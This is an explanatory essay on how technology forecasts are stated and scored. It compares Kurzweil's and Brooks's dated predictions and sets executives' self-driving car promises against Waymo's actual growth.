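# Why technologists' predictions succeeded in some fields and failed in others

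## How technology forecasts are stated and scored

A technology forecast states what a technology will be able to do, or how many people will use it, by a future date. Companies make forecasts when they launch projects and raise money, commentators make them in books and columns, and researchers make them when surveyed about their own field. In the 2000s and 2010s, people made many forecasts about self-driving cars, virtual reality, space travel, life extension and machine learning. Enough of the deadlines have now passed to compare these forecasts with what happened.

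In September 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would carry most Lyft rides within five years (Krisher 2016, *Exec: Most Lyft rides will be in autonomous cars in 5 years*). A few months earlier, machine-learning researchers had estimated that AI was about 43 years from routinely proving publishable theorems (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). But AI helped prove a major theorem before self-driving cars carried most Lyft rides. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann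 Hypothesis*, 2026). Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was then open in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

How wrong the two forecasts were depends on what exactly the forecasters claimed, and how firmly.

### Four kinds of claim

"Machines will do X by 2030" can mean that a well-funded team could build a machine that does X with methods known by then. It can also mean that somebody will have demonstrated such a machine at least once, that customers will be able to buy one, or that people will widely use them.

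Suppose a forecaster writes in 2018, "By 2025 robots will pick strawberries." In 2020 engineers show on paper that existing cameras and grippers are good enough. In 2024 a university team films a robot clearing a greenhouse row without bruising the fruit. The forecast is now true as a claim about what is possible and what has been demonstrated. But in 2025 no farmer can order such a robot, because the prototype takes half a minute per berry and needs a graduate student to supervise it, and human pickers still bring in nearly all the harvest. The forecast is false as a claim about what is sold or used, so the forecaster and a critic can honestly disagree about whether it came true.

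Capability forecasts are claims about what a technology will be able to do by a given date, whether or not anyone uses it. They include claims that something will be possible or will be demonstrated, while claims about sale and use are deployment forecasts.

A technology can be on sale for years without being widely adopted. The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks 640 energy technologies through five stages: concept, prototype, demonstration, commercial availability and wide deployment. *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (IEA, 2026) reports that about 40% of the designs not yet on sale in 2020 have since moved up a stage, compared with only 20% of those already on sale. Around 115 technologies are available but not adopted, and almost 80 of those have been available for more than five years. Energy hardware develops slowly and is heavily regulated, so these percentages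 shouldn't be applied to software, but products in other fields also stall after launch. Brooks, a roboticist who has tracked his own dated predictions since 2018, thinks many people go wrong by assuming that research, hype, deployment and economic change all move at the same speed (*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, 2026).

Zimmer made a strong deployment forecast, covering most rides on a national network. Grace and colleagues asked when milestones would become "feasible", so the answers they collected are capability forecasts. Their respondents' date for truck driving, 2027, is an estimate of when machines could do the job, not of how many truckers will still be working. Lyft's date and the theorem date are therefore different kinds of claim. The puzzle remains even when we compare forecasts of the same kind, because the survey respondents also put trucks decades ahead of theorems.

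### Targets, pundits' dates, medians and probabilities

A company target is a date announced by a firm that is building or selling the technology, usually with no probability attached. Lyft announced one, then repeated it in a slide presentation and added a goal of one billion electric autonomous rides a year by 2025. Managers may announce a target to hurry their engineers or impress investors while privately expecting to miss it, and outsiders cannot tell when they are doing this.

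How much a miss counts against a forecaster depends on the probability they gave the event. Suppose Lyft's managers privately gave their target a 30% chance. Then missing it was the most likely outcome, and the miss is no evidence that they misjudged the technology. If someone else had published a 90% forecast of the same event, that forecast would have implied a 10% chance of a miss, one-seventh of the managers' 70%. An accurate forecaster would miss three independent 90% forecasts in a row one time in a thousand.

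A missed target can still help readers judge the next target from the same source. The New York Times counted 602 dated business goals that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had set over 15 years. NDTV reported that he met about 19% of them on time and that about 35% came late or never. Readers can use those shares as a starting point for judging a new date from Musk, without settling what he believed about the old ones.

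Pundits have no product to deliver, so their commercial motive is weaker, although a striking date does sell books. Their dates also come without a probability, so "by 2030" may mean near-certainty or a hunch.

A survey's median date is the year by which the group, taken together, gave an event a 50% chance of having happened. Grace and colleagues put some questions in the form "by what year is there a 50% chance?" and others in the form "how likely is it within 25 years?" They fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average crossed 50%. If the group's probabilities are accurate, about half of all events should happen before their median dates, some of them long before. One early arrival therefore doesn't refute the forecasts, but a long run of errors in the same direction would.

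The medians also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In that 2016 survey, the researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans within 45 years. Another group of respondents, asked a logically similar question about automating every occupation, gave 122 years. The survey's regression implies that asking for a year instead of a probability shortened the expected wait by about 30%. Grace (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked a larger sample of AI researchers the occupations question and got a median of 2116, whereas a survey only one year earlier had given 2164. Because the medians vary this much, a miss of about ten years is less significant than it appears.

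A probabilistic forecast states the event, the deadline and the probability, and is the only one of these types that anyone can score exactly.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at 70%. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day will also be calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

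The Brier score rewards calibration and also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives it as the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. A score of zero is perfect and one is the worst possible. For example, Ana gives 60% and Ben gives 10% to an event that does not happen, and each gives the same probability as before to a second event, which does happen.

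| Forecaster | Event that does not happen | Event that happens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (60%) | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Ben (10%) | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.41 |

Ben has a much better score than Ana after one event but a much worse one after two. Ana's score after two is still slightly worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% to everything. If each gives the same probability as before to eight more events, and none of them happens, Ana's average over the ten worsens to 0.34 and Ben's improves to 0.09. Ben gave every event a 10% chance, and one in ten happened, as his forecasts implied. Judgments of forecasters based on one or two famous cases can reverse as easily as the ranking does between the first two columns of the table.

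Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters an incentive to state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p and announces f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that scoring by the unsquared gap would remove this incentive. Someone who believes the chance is 70% would expect a gap of 0.42 from saying 70% and only 0.30 from saying 100%, so they would do best to exaggerate.

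An example of a good score is the 0.086 that Kučinskas and colleagues report for superforecasters, people chosen for a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, on a benchmark named ForecastBench. Someone who always gave a 71% chance to things that happen and 29% to things that don't would get the same score. The best AI models scored 0.103 at the time and have since roughly caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

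Few well-known technology forecasts came with a probability, so nobody can compute a Brier score for the rest. Scorers can only use a forecast's wording and date to judge whether the predicted event happened and, if not, how late it is. These judgments go wrong in some predictable ways.

### Hazards in scoring

Words change meaning between the forecast and the deadline. Brooks recalls that "self-driving car" used to mean a family car that anyone could own and that needed no driver. People now use it for a taxi service. Someone who promised self-driving cars by 2020 can claim partial credit for the taxis, and a critic can answer that no such family car is for sale. The taxis' remote staff complicate scoring further. A service is usually called driverless if it offers rides with nobody in the car able to drive it, even if remote staff may advise it. Brooks had to add a category to his scorecard,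 "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what was predicted but have undisclosed human involvement.

The problem is worse in AI. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere mentions a fellow forecaster who knew of at least five working definitions of human-level AI. A strict reading can also deny credit for a major achievement. The theorem milestone in the 2016 survey required AI to prove publishable theorems routinely and autonomously, and to come up with the theorems itself. A single proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not qualify, because humans posed the question, even though it is vastly harder than a typical publishable theorem. The best protection is to score the original text, which is why Brooks has not changed the wording of his 2018 predictions.

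People also remember forecasts selectively. They remember that flying cars never came, but lose interest in correct forecasts once they take the technology for granted. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) cites a review of forecasts that experts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, against less than half in every other field. Few people would guess the 80% figure from the jokes about old predictions. Forecasters, however, tend to select their successes, and Sempere quotes an analysis in which poor forecasters used a few lucky hits to sell their next batch. Writing down a whole set of forecasts in advance and scoring every one reduces both distortions.

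Forecasts are hard to score before their deadlines pass. *The Daily Beast* reported, citing the New York Times count, that Musk fulfilled nearly three-quarters of his goals in 2015 and fewer than half on schedule by 2020. But some of the later goals had not yet reached their target dates, so part of that decline may come from counting too early. In a starker example from Sempere, a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year takes 50 years on average to arrive, and until it does, someone who says 0% every year has a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. The Brier score barely helps, since over 50 years with one catastrophe, the accurate forecaster accumulates 0.98 penalty points and the one who ruled it out accumulates 1.00.

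Distant dates also bias an interim score in one direction. By 2026, a median of 2059 can have proved too late, if the event has already happened, but it cannot yet have proved too early. Anyone who scores the 2016 survey today will therefore find only errors of pessimism among its distant dates. This explains some of the contrast between cars and theorems, because nobody would know yet if AI had been on course to reach the theorem milestone in 2090. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, lists as an open question whether accuracy on short-range forecasts predicts accuracy on long-range ones at all. Sempere suspects that it may not, since assuming that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good habit for next year's questions but possibly a bad one for the next thirty years.

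### What "transformative AI" means

The forecasts with the most at stake concern transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It is broader than "artificial general intelligence", a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can, because AI that excelled only at scientific research could transform the world while lacking many human abilities. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that readers kept taking the term to mean a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase people generally use for a much smaller change. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history,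 and the change that followed the original industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

Karnofsky gave two definitions of transformative AI. The short one requires AI to bring about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The detailed one lists several ways to qualify, including being *capable* of doing the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of human workers. AI could pass that test before it was widely deployed, while most people still went to work as usual. Karnofsky used the detailed definition for his forecast, which gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036. Because he wrote "at least", neither outcome alone will contradict the forecast.

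## Two forecasters scored across several fields: Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks

Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each published dated forecasts about several fields, which lets readers compare how the same person's predictions fared in different fields. Kurzweil, an inventor who later became a director of engineering at Google, was the best-known technological optimist of the period. Brooks, who has built and sold robots for decades, wrote his predictions partly to answer the optimists.

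### Kurzweil's method

Kurzweil begins with computing, where the number of calculations a dollar could buy had grown exponentially for decades, doubling at fairly regular intervals. He argued that better technology speeds up further improvements, so the intervals should shrink. He called this the law of accelerating returns, and wrote in 2005 that it "applies to all of technology, indeed to any evolutionary process". He accepted that growth in any single technology eventually levels off, but expected a new technology to take over each time.

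In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil used this rule to predict life in 2009 and 2019. By 2009, people would dictate most text, and driverless cars would use intelligent highways. By 2019, reliable household robots would be everywhere, and glasses or contact lenses would put their wearers in virtual reality.

Kurzweil's forecast of computing power is the easiest to check because it specifies a speed and a price. He predicted that by 2019, a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars would perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. A blog post, Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), compares this with that year's iMac Pro, which performed about 11 trillion. The comparison is reasonable because the iMac Pro cost about $5,000, and Kurzweil's $4,000 is about $6,100 after inflation. The machine fell short by a factor of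 about 1,800. Closing that gap would take about 11 years if computing power per dollar doubled every year, or 22 if it doubled every two years.

Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy a trillion calculations per second in 2009. Reaching his 2019 figure from there required a 5,000-fold improvement in ten years, or a doubling about every ten months. The engineer Dan Luu, who graded several futurists in 2022, refused to score either figure because Kurzweil never defined a "calculation" and peak speed is a poor measure of a computer. Counting the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use would narrow the gap in 2019 but not close it.

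Luu traces the error to the way Kurzweil drew his curve. Most of his points came from silicon chips, but one very old point came from before silicon, when components were shrinking at a different rate, and it bent the curve upward. Kurzweil extended the trend without examining what was producing it, while chip engineers had reasons to expect a slowdown. Shrinking a transistor had also cut its power use, so chips could run faster without overheating, but engineers expected that benefit to end soon. Luu remembers undergraduate classes discussing this at the time.

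### Scores from 86% to 7%

Several people have graded Kurzweil's forecasts, and their results hardly seem to describe the same man.

| Grader | Statements graded | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% true or weakly true |
| A second volunteer group, for 2009 | 171 | 30% true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | about 24% true or weakly true |
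| Luu | 59 | 7% |

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil assessed his own forecasts field by field. He counted 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wanted graders with no stake in the result. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book into 172 statements and gave each volunteer a randomly ordered list. Nine people returned 531 ratings on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong allowed Kurzweil two extra years but told the volunteers not to give him the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous statements. He told them to consider whether someone who believed a statement in 1999 could have profited from it. Obvious statements still counted, so "computers will get faster" would be a success.

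The ratings were split almost evenly, with 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of graders, recruited through a volunteering site and given nearly the same instructions, was harsher. It rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false, which suggests the score depends partly on who grades.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 assessors. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told them to ignore the effects of COVID-19, which had just moved many lessons and meetings online and would have made some failed forecasts look correct. Kurzweil did much worse over twenty years than over ten. About 12% of the ratings were "true", 12% "weakly true" and slightly more than half "false".

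Luu's 7% and the 86% figure come from different lists of forecasts, although people often quote them as grades for the same list. Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited a Wikipedia page in support of the 86% figure, so Luu graded the forecasts on that page. They come from several books and have dates from 1985 to 2019. Luu found four correct out of 59, or seven out of 62 with some borderline cases included.

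Graders also differ over statements with several parts. Kurzweil wrote that neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by mutation and selection, would be in wide use by 2019. Only neural networks were. Luu marked the statement false because of the "and", while a more generous grader could call it weakly true. Splitting a prediction into separate statements can raise a forecaster's score. Armstrong's list had one entry saying that intelligent roads were in use for long-distance travel and another saying that local roads were still mostly conventional. One volunteer, commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, had marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one out of two even though the intelligent roads he predicted weren't built.

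Loose wording gives forecasters even more room to score their own predictions favorably. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that if he meant they would shrink into pocket devices, this had already happened, since the Treo and BlackBerry smartphones came out in 2002. If he meant something stronger, he was wrong.

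Armstrong's 12% is a share of all the ratings, not of the statements. Luu averaged the ratings for each statement and found that only three of the 105 averages were close enough to "true" to round to it. Luu also objects that the pooled total is meaningless because assessors could skip statements. This objection is weak for 2019, because 24 of the 34 assessors rated every statement, and Armstrong found that leaving out those who had skipped around made no noticeable difference.

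Averaging can also hide a large majority. Suppose 29 assessors call a statement true (1 on the scale) and five call it false (5). The average is 1.6, which rounds to "weakly true", so Luu's count excludes the statement even though 85% of the assessors thought it was true. Averaging also lowers the count of false statements. Only 32 statements, or 30%, averaged close to "false", though more than half of all ratings were "false". Luu's count of three out of 105 therefore includes only statements that assessors rated true almost unanimously.

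Armstrong's percentages seem the best guide, though they include partial successes. By his count, Kurzweil's success rate was 30% to 42% over ten years and about a quarter over twenty. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, but nobody has worked out what success rate to expect by chance. Commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that a forecaster can raise the percentage by making safe predictions, or by predicting faster chips in five kinds of machine and counting each as a separate success.

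### Software did better than hardware or medicine

An overall percentage also hides large differences between fields. Luu published a verdict on most of the statements, and the few successes include giving a computer spoken commands (due in 2009) and much better machine translation (due in 2019). Neither impressed Luu, because voice commands worked badly in 2009 and "better than in 1999" was a low standard for translation. But some of the failed software forecasts came true later. Luu marked computers that make their own art and music as false for 2019, and they are common now. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed in 2020 that live captions and usable translation apps had arrived only in the previous few years, and that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the language software of 1999.

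Kurzweil's predictions about displays and virtual reality did badly. He expected a single pair of glasses or lenses to overlay information on the world, place virtual objects in it, or block it out. Luu marked this false because these jobs still needed separate devices, and the overlays covered only a small part of the wearer's view. Speech and gestures hadn't replaced the keyboard either. Armstrong's assessors were unanimous on only five of the 105 statements, all of which they judged false, and he noted how much the virtual reality forecasts had hurt Kurzweil's score. Kurzweil also expected carbon nanotubes to become the main material for computer circuits, but chips are still made of silicon.

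In medicine, Luu gave Kurzweil credit for the wide use of cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, though their use had been growing slowly since before 1999. His bolder medical forecasts failed. Powered leg braces for paralysed people hadn't come into general use. Future and Cosmos noted that American life expectancy was 78.9 years in 2019, when Kurzweil had expected more than one hundred.

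These comparisons use small numbers of statements, and Luu's verdicts are one person's opinion. Still, it makes sense that predictions about software would do best. Brooks points out in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that another copy of a program costs nothing to manufacture. Glasses need factories and have to be comfortable, and a treatment has to work in a human body.

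Kurzweil's most famous open forecast also concerns software. He predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, which is three years away. In the test, a judge holds written conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Whether a machine has already passed depends on the rules, because five minutes of chat with a member of the public is a much easier test than hours of questioning by experts. Brooks noticed that the press hardly mentioned the test when ChatGPT appeared, and he thought such systems, though inconsistent, had gone well beyond the old comparisons. Kurzweil looks likely to be right, and he may have been too cautious.

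This is surprising because Kurzweil's forecast of computing power was so far off. He expected machines to reach human-level conversation after ordinary people could buy the computing power of a brain, which they still can't. Companies built machines that could converse this well by spending far more than any consumer would. According to Brooks, training a new language model now costs billions of dollars. A capability forecast can come true despite this kind of error because it takes only one very expensive machine, which isn't enough to fulfill Kurzweil's forecasts about what everyone would wear or own.

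### Brooks's predictions of 1 January 2018

Brooks published three tables of predictions, on cars, on robotics and AI, and on human spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050. He predicted that each event would happen "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or not in his lifetime, which he takes to mean not before 2050. Under the scoring rules in his first *Predictions Scorecard*, "no earlier than 2019" is right if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2018.

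A "no earlier than" prediction is very safe for a sceptic because it fails only if the event happens before the stated date. Brooks gave 2036 as the earliest year for a permanent settlement on Mars. He now doubts that anyone will land there before 2040, and calls his prediction wildly optimistic. Yet he writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he expects to check it off as "not wrong" when 2036 comes. By July 2026 he had scored every prediction with a date before 2030, seven of them ahead of their deadlines.

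The table lists eight of his predictions. The last column scores each one, as originally worded, against what had happened by December 2026. Taxis with remote advisers count as driverless.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | His own verdict | Reading of the original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in part of a major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | No earlier than 2032 | Not truly achieved, because remote staff help | Too pessimistic by about eight years |
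| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Right, called early | Almost certainly right, as Waymo was in 14 cities in November 2026 |
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Right: large language models | Right about the date, wrong about the technology |
| A conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repeated patterns | Lab demo no earlier than 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic | Debatable, as chatbots can now keep notes between conversations |
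| A robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house | Lab demo no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | Right, called early | Right on the demo, very likely right on use |
| People reach orbit on US rockets | One company by 2021, two by 2022 | First right, second three years late | SpaceX on time in 2020, Boeing about 18 months late |
| Cargo lands on Mars for later crews | No earlier than 2026 | Right, but far too optimistic | Right |
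| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | No earlier than 2022, by 2026 | First date right, second too optimistic | The same, as one operator is rebuilding its fleet and the other has paused |

Brooks grades his own predictions, and an outsider would agree with most of his grades. He is sometimes harsher than necessary. For example, he gives himself no credit for his prediction about a conversational agent because language models still lack a proper memory of events, although the products have come close to what he described.

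In January 2026 Brooks judged that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, although readers had taken him for a pessimist. In 2018 people objected to his prediction that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of US sales before 2027, but their share in 2025 was less than 8.5%. He had also hoped for faster progress on robots that help elderly people wash or get out of bed, and there is still no solid demonstration of even one such task. His large errors of pessimism were about driverless taxis and SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose growth in launches he did not foresee.

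### Two disputed verdicts

Brooks won't call Waymo's taxis driverless because three groups of people help them: customer agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who view a car's camera images and give it instructions such as which way to turn, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers have left open. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how much the cars could depend on this help. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but some had sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks argues that this isn't what companies were promising in 2018.

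Brooks is right that remote help matters, because its cost affects whether the taxis make money. But he acknowledges that the staff advise the cars and do not steer them, and his 2018 prediction did not mention remote help. It described a taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, within a limited area if necessary. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. His better defence is that the cars don't always go where he asks. *Four Time Scales* describes a ride that ended somewhere other than his house, even after he spent more than 20 minutes on the phone with customer support. Such problems make the service imperfect, but they hardly justify waiting until 2032 to say that it exists.

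In July 2026 Brooks relaxed his definition to count services with remote operators towards the 50-city prediction. He wins that prediction under either definition, but he would lose the 2032 prediction if he applied the relaxed definition to it too.

Brooks marked his prediction of a next big thing "beyond deep learning" as correct, although he admitted that he had no idea it would be language models. He had predicted that it would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers about it. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, became the big thing in 2023, and the key paper on their design had come out in 2017.

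But language models are a form of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Brooks himself describes language models as built on such networks "with many more layers". The neighbouring predictions in his 2018 table show that he expected something beyond deep learning. He predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over, and that investors would eventually realise they needed something more. As late as January 2023 he thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

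Armstrong judged Kurzweil's predictions by whether someone who believed them would have profited, and that test works well here. An investor who took this prediction literally in 2018 would have moved money out of deep learning just before its greatest success. One could reply that the 2017 design was new enough to count as a separate advance, and that "next big thing" is partly a claim about public attention. Even then, the prediction would be weakly true at best.

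Brooks applies different standards in these two cases. He judges Waymo by how the technology works rather than how it looks to a passenger, but he judges language models by their public impact, even though they work in the way he said the field would leave behind. Both choices protect his score. I doubt he does this deliberately, since he publishes his original wording and all the evidence against himself, but the inconsistency is a reason to have other people grade even a careful forecaster.

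### What the optimist and the sceptic got wrong

The two men disagreed about the pace of change, but many of their errors were similar. Both were too optimistic about machines that have to work in the physical world. Kurzweil expected reliable household robots everywhere by 2019. Brooks thought a lab might demonstrate a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps from 2026 onwards, and in July 2026 he reported that nobody had. He was much closer than Kurzweil, but he now thinks his dates for a product, 2030 and 2035, may also be too early. Kurzweil is an optimist and Brooks a sceptic, so their shared error probably has more to do with robots than with temperament.

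Driverless cars fit this pattern less neatly. Kurzweil predicted they would be on highways by 2009, and Brooks predicted that a flexible city taxi service would arrive no earlier than 2032. The service arrived between those dates.

Both also applied one rule to fields that moved at different speeds. Kurzweil assumed that progress accelerates, and Brooks assumed, roughly, that everything takes longer than people expect. Brooks sometimes applied his rule mechanically. SpaceX had said that it would land cargo on Mars by 2022, four years after he was writing, so he doubled the wait and wrote 2026. Doubling was not nearly enough for Mars, yet he was too cautious about taxis. Armstrong suggested grading Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 again in 2029, in case Kurzweil is ten years early, and in 2039, in case he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. But no single correction can fit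 both machine translation, which arrived roughly on time, and nanotube circuits, which are nowhere near replacing silicon.

Each man got an important date in AI about right without foreseeing how the advance would happen. Kurzweil expected cheap computers as powerful as a brain, and Brooks expected a successor to deep learning. Brooks says of 2023, "I was lucky on that date." A correct date is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understood the technology.

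## Self-driving cars: the dates promised and the service that arrived

Between 2004 and 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held three races for driverless vehicles. In the first, across the Mojave Desert, every entrant failed within 8 miles of the start of a roughly 150-mile course. The next year five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and a team from Stanford University won. DARPA held the 2007 race in a mock town with traffic, and Carnegie Mellon University won it with a converted Chevrolet Tahoe. This rapid progress made driverless cars on ordinary streets seem close.

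Google recruited engineers from both winning teams and began its own project in January 2009. It had spent $1.1 billion by the end of 2015, and a year later it turned the project into a separate company, Waymo. Competitors joined in a hurry. Uber's managers started a programme in 2015 because they feared that missing out would ruin their business, as McFarland recounts in *Self-driving cars were supposed to take over the road. What happened?* In March 2016 General Motors (GM) bought Cruise, a start-up with 40 employees, for a reported $1 billion. Cruise didn't yet have a plan for bringing its technology to market, according to Griffith (2016), in *Who Will Build the Next Great Car Company?*

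Engineers describe how much a car can do by itself on a scale from 0 to 5, maintained by the standards body SAE International. Up to level 2, a person drives with some help from the car. At level 3, the car drives in certain conditions, but a person must take over when it signals. A level 4 car never needs anyone to take over but works only in certain places or weather, while a level 5 car can drive anywhere a person can.

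### Nine claims and their outcomes

Most of the executives who promised self-driving cars gave dates but didn't specify a level of automation. The table compares nine of their claims with what happened. Gizmodo Australia collected the claims from Baidu, Lyft and Honda in 2021, and McFarland reports those from Ford and GM. The claims by Eric Schmidt and Lior Ron come from Griffith's article.

| Speaker and year | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
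|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google co-founder, 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Three years late, in the Phoenix area |
| Wang Jin, Baidu, 2015 | Chinese consumers will be able to buy driverless cars | 2020 | Missed; Baidu has run driverless taxis since 2022 |
| Eric Schmidt, chairman of Google's parent company, 2016 | Google's cars will be commercially available in "some years, not decades" | None | Right, as a taxi service |
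| Lior Ron, co-founder of the truck start-up Otto, 2016 | Self-driving truck technology will reach the market in less than five years | 2021 | Missed; Uber bought Otto and dropped the trucks in 2018 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | "The majority" of Lyft rides will be in fully autonomous cars "within five years" | 2021 | Missed |
| Ford, 2016 | Fully self-driving vehicles will be in broad use | 2021 | Missed |
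| GM, 2017 | Mass production of fully autonomous vehicles | 2019 | Missed |
| Honda, 2017 | A level 3 car will be on the market | 2020 | About three months late |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | One million robotaxis will be on the road | 2020 | Missed; Tesla's first robotaxi rides came in 2025 |

Zimmer, Ford, GM and Musk all promised large numbers of vehicles, so a working car alone wouldn't have fulfilled their predictions. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, before the deadlines Lyft and Ford had set, but the Lyft and Ford forecasts still failed completely. Schmidt and Honda predicted only that a product would be available.

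Brooks keeps a longer list of 20 predictions that major executives had made by 2017. In January 2026 he reported that none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true, even late, and that some were seven years overdue. Brooks defines self-driving strictly, but the promises of mass production would hardly count as kept under a looser definition.

He uses his list to illustrate how strong the hype was, so it doesn't represent everything people expected. When Griffith surveyed the industry in June 2016, predictions for fully autonomous cars ranged from the following year to 2050. In 2017 the consulting firm McKinsey wrote that level 4 vehicles would "probably" appear within five years, at first only in limited areas. It added that proving them safe might take years, because engineers would have to expose the systems to many uncommon situations. Gizmodo Australia called this "remarkably prescient",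 and it still looks accurate. The forecast was hedged and covered only a first product in a few places, which may be why it attracted less attention than Musk's prediction of a million cars.

### The companies that gave up

Uber sold its self-driving programme in 2020, after a costly lawsuit with Alphabet over trade secrets. Lyft sold its own to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021, the year by which Zimmer had expected most rides to be autonomous. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which they had jointly funded, and Ford turned to systems that assist a human driver.

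Cruise lasted longer. By the summer of 2022 it was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco at night, and McFarland reports 84 trips in June, 224 in July and 416 in August. It had lost $1.4 billion that year, but Kyle Vogt, its chief executive, said 2023 would be the start of "our rapid scaling phase", and Cruise did expand to other cities. Then a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Brooks notes that the company was not entirely open about what had happened. GM suspended the service in late 2023 and disbanded it a year later.

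Brooks also points out that every American company that had run taxis with nobody inside to supervise had a large corporation as its full or partial owner. Such backing was necessary because the losses went on for so long, but it wasn't sufficient, since GM was a large corporation too. Alphabet has kept paying for 17 years, and it reportedly provided most of the additional $16 billion that Waymo raised in February 2026.

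### Waymo's growth

Waymo was providing 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. It reported 250,000 a week in April 2025 and more than 400,000 in February 2026. That month, Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) put the total for 2025 at 15 million rides. In late March 2026 the company announced 500,000 a week. Weekly rides had grown tenfold in 22 months, doubling every six to seven months.

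Since then the official figure for weekly paid rides has barely changed. A spokesperson was still saying "over half a million" in November, according to FutureSearch's *What will Waymo or Alphabet report as the weekly paid ride figure* (2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting publisher, thinks the true number is between 550,000 and 700,000, partly because Waymo's cars went from driving about 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter to 6 million in late November.

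Mileage may be a poor guide to rides, however. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. The same data include a firmer count of rides in the state, which reached a record of about 357,000 a week in September 2026. The service was therefore still growing, though probably more slowly than its mileage.

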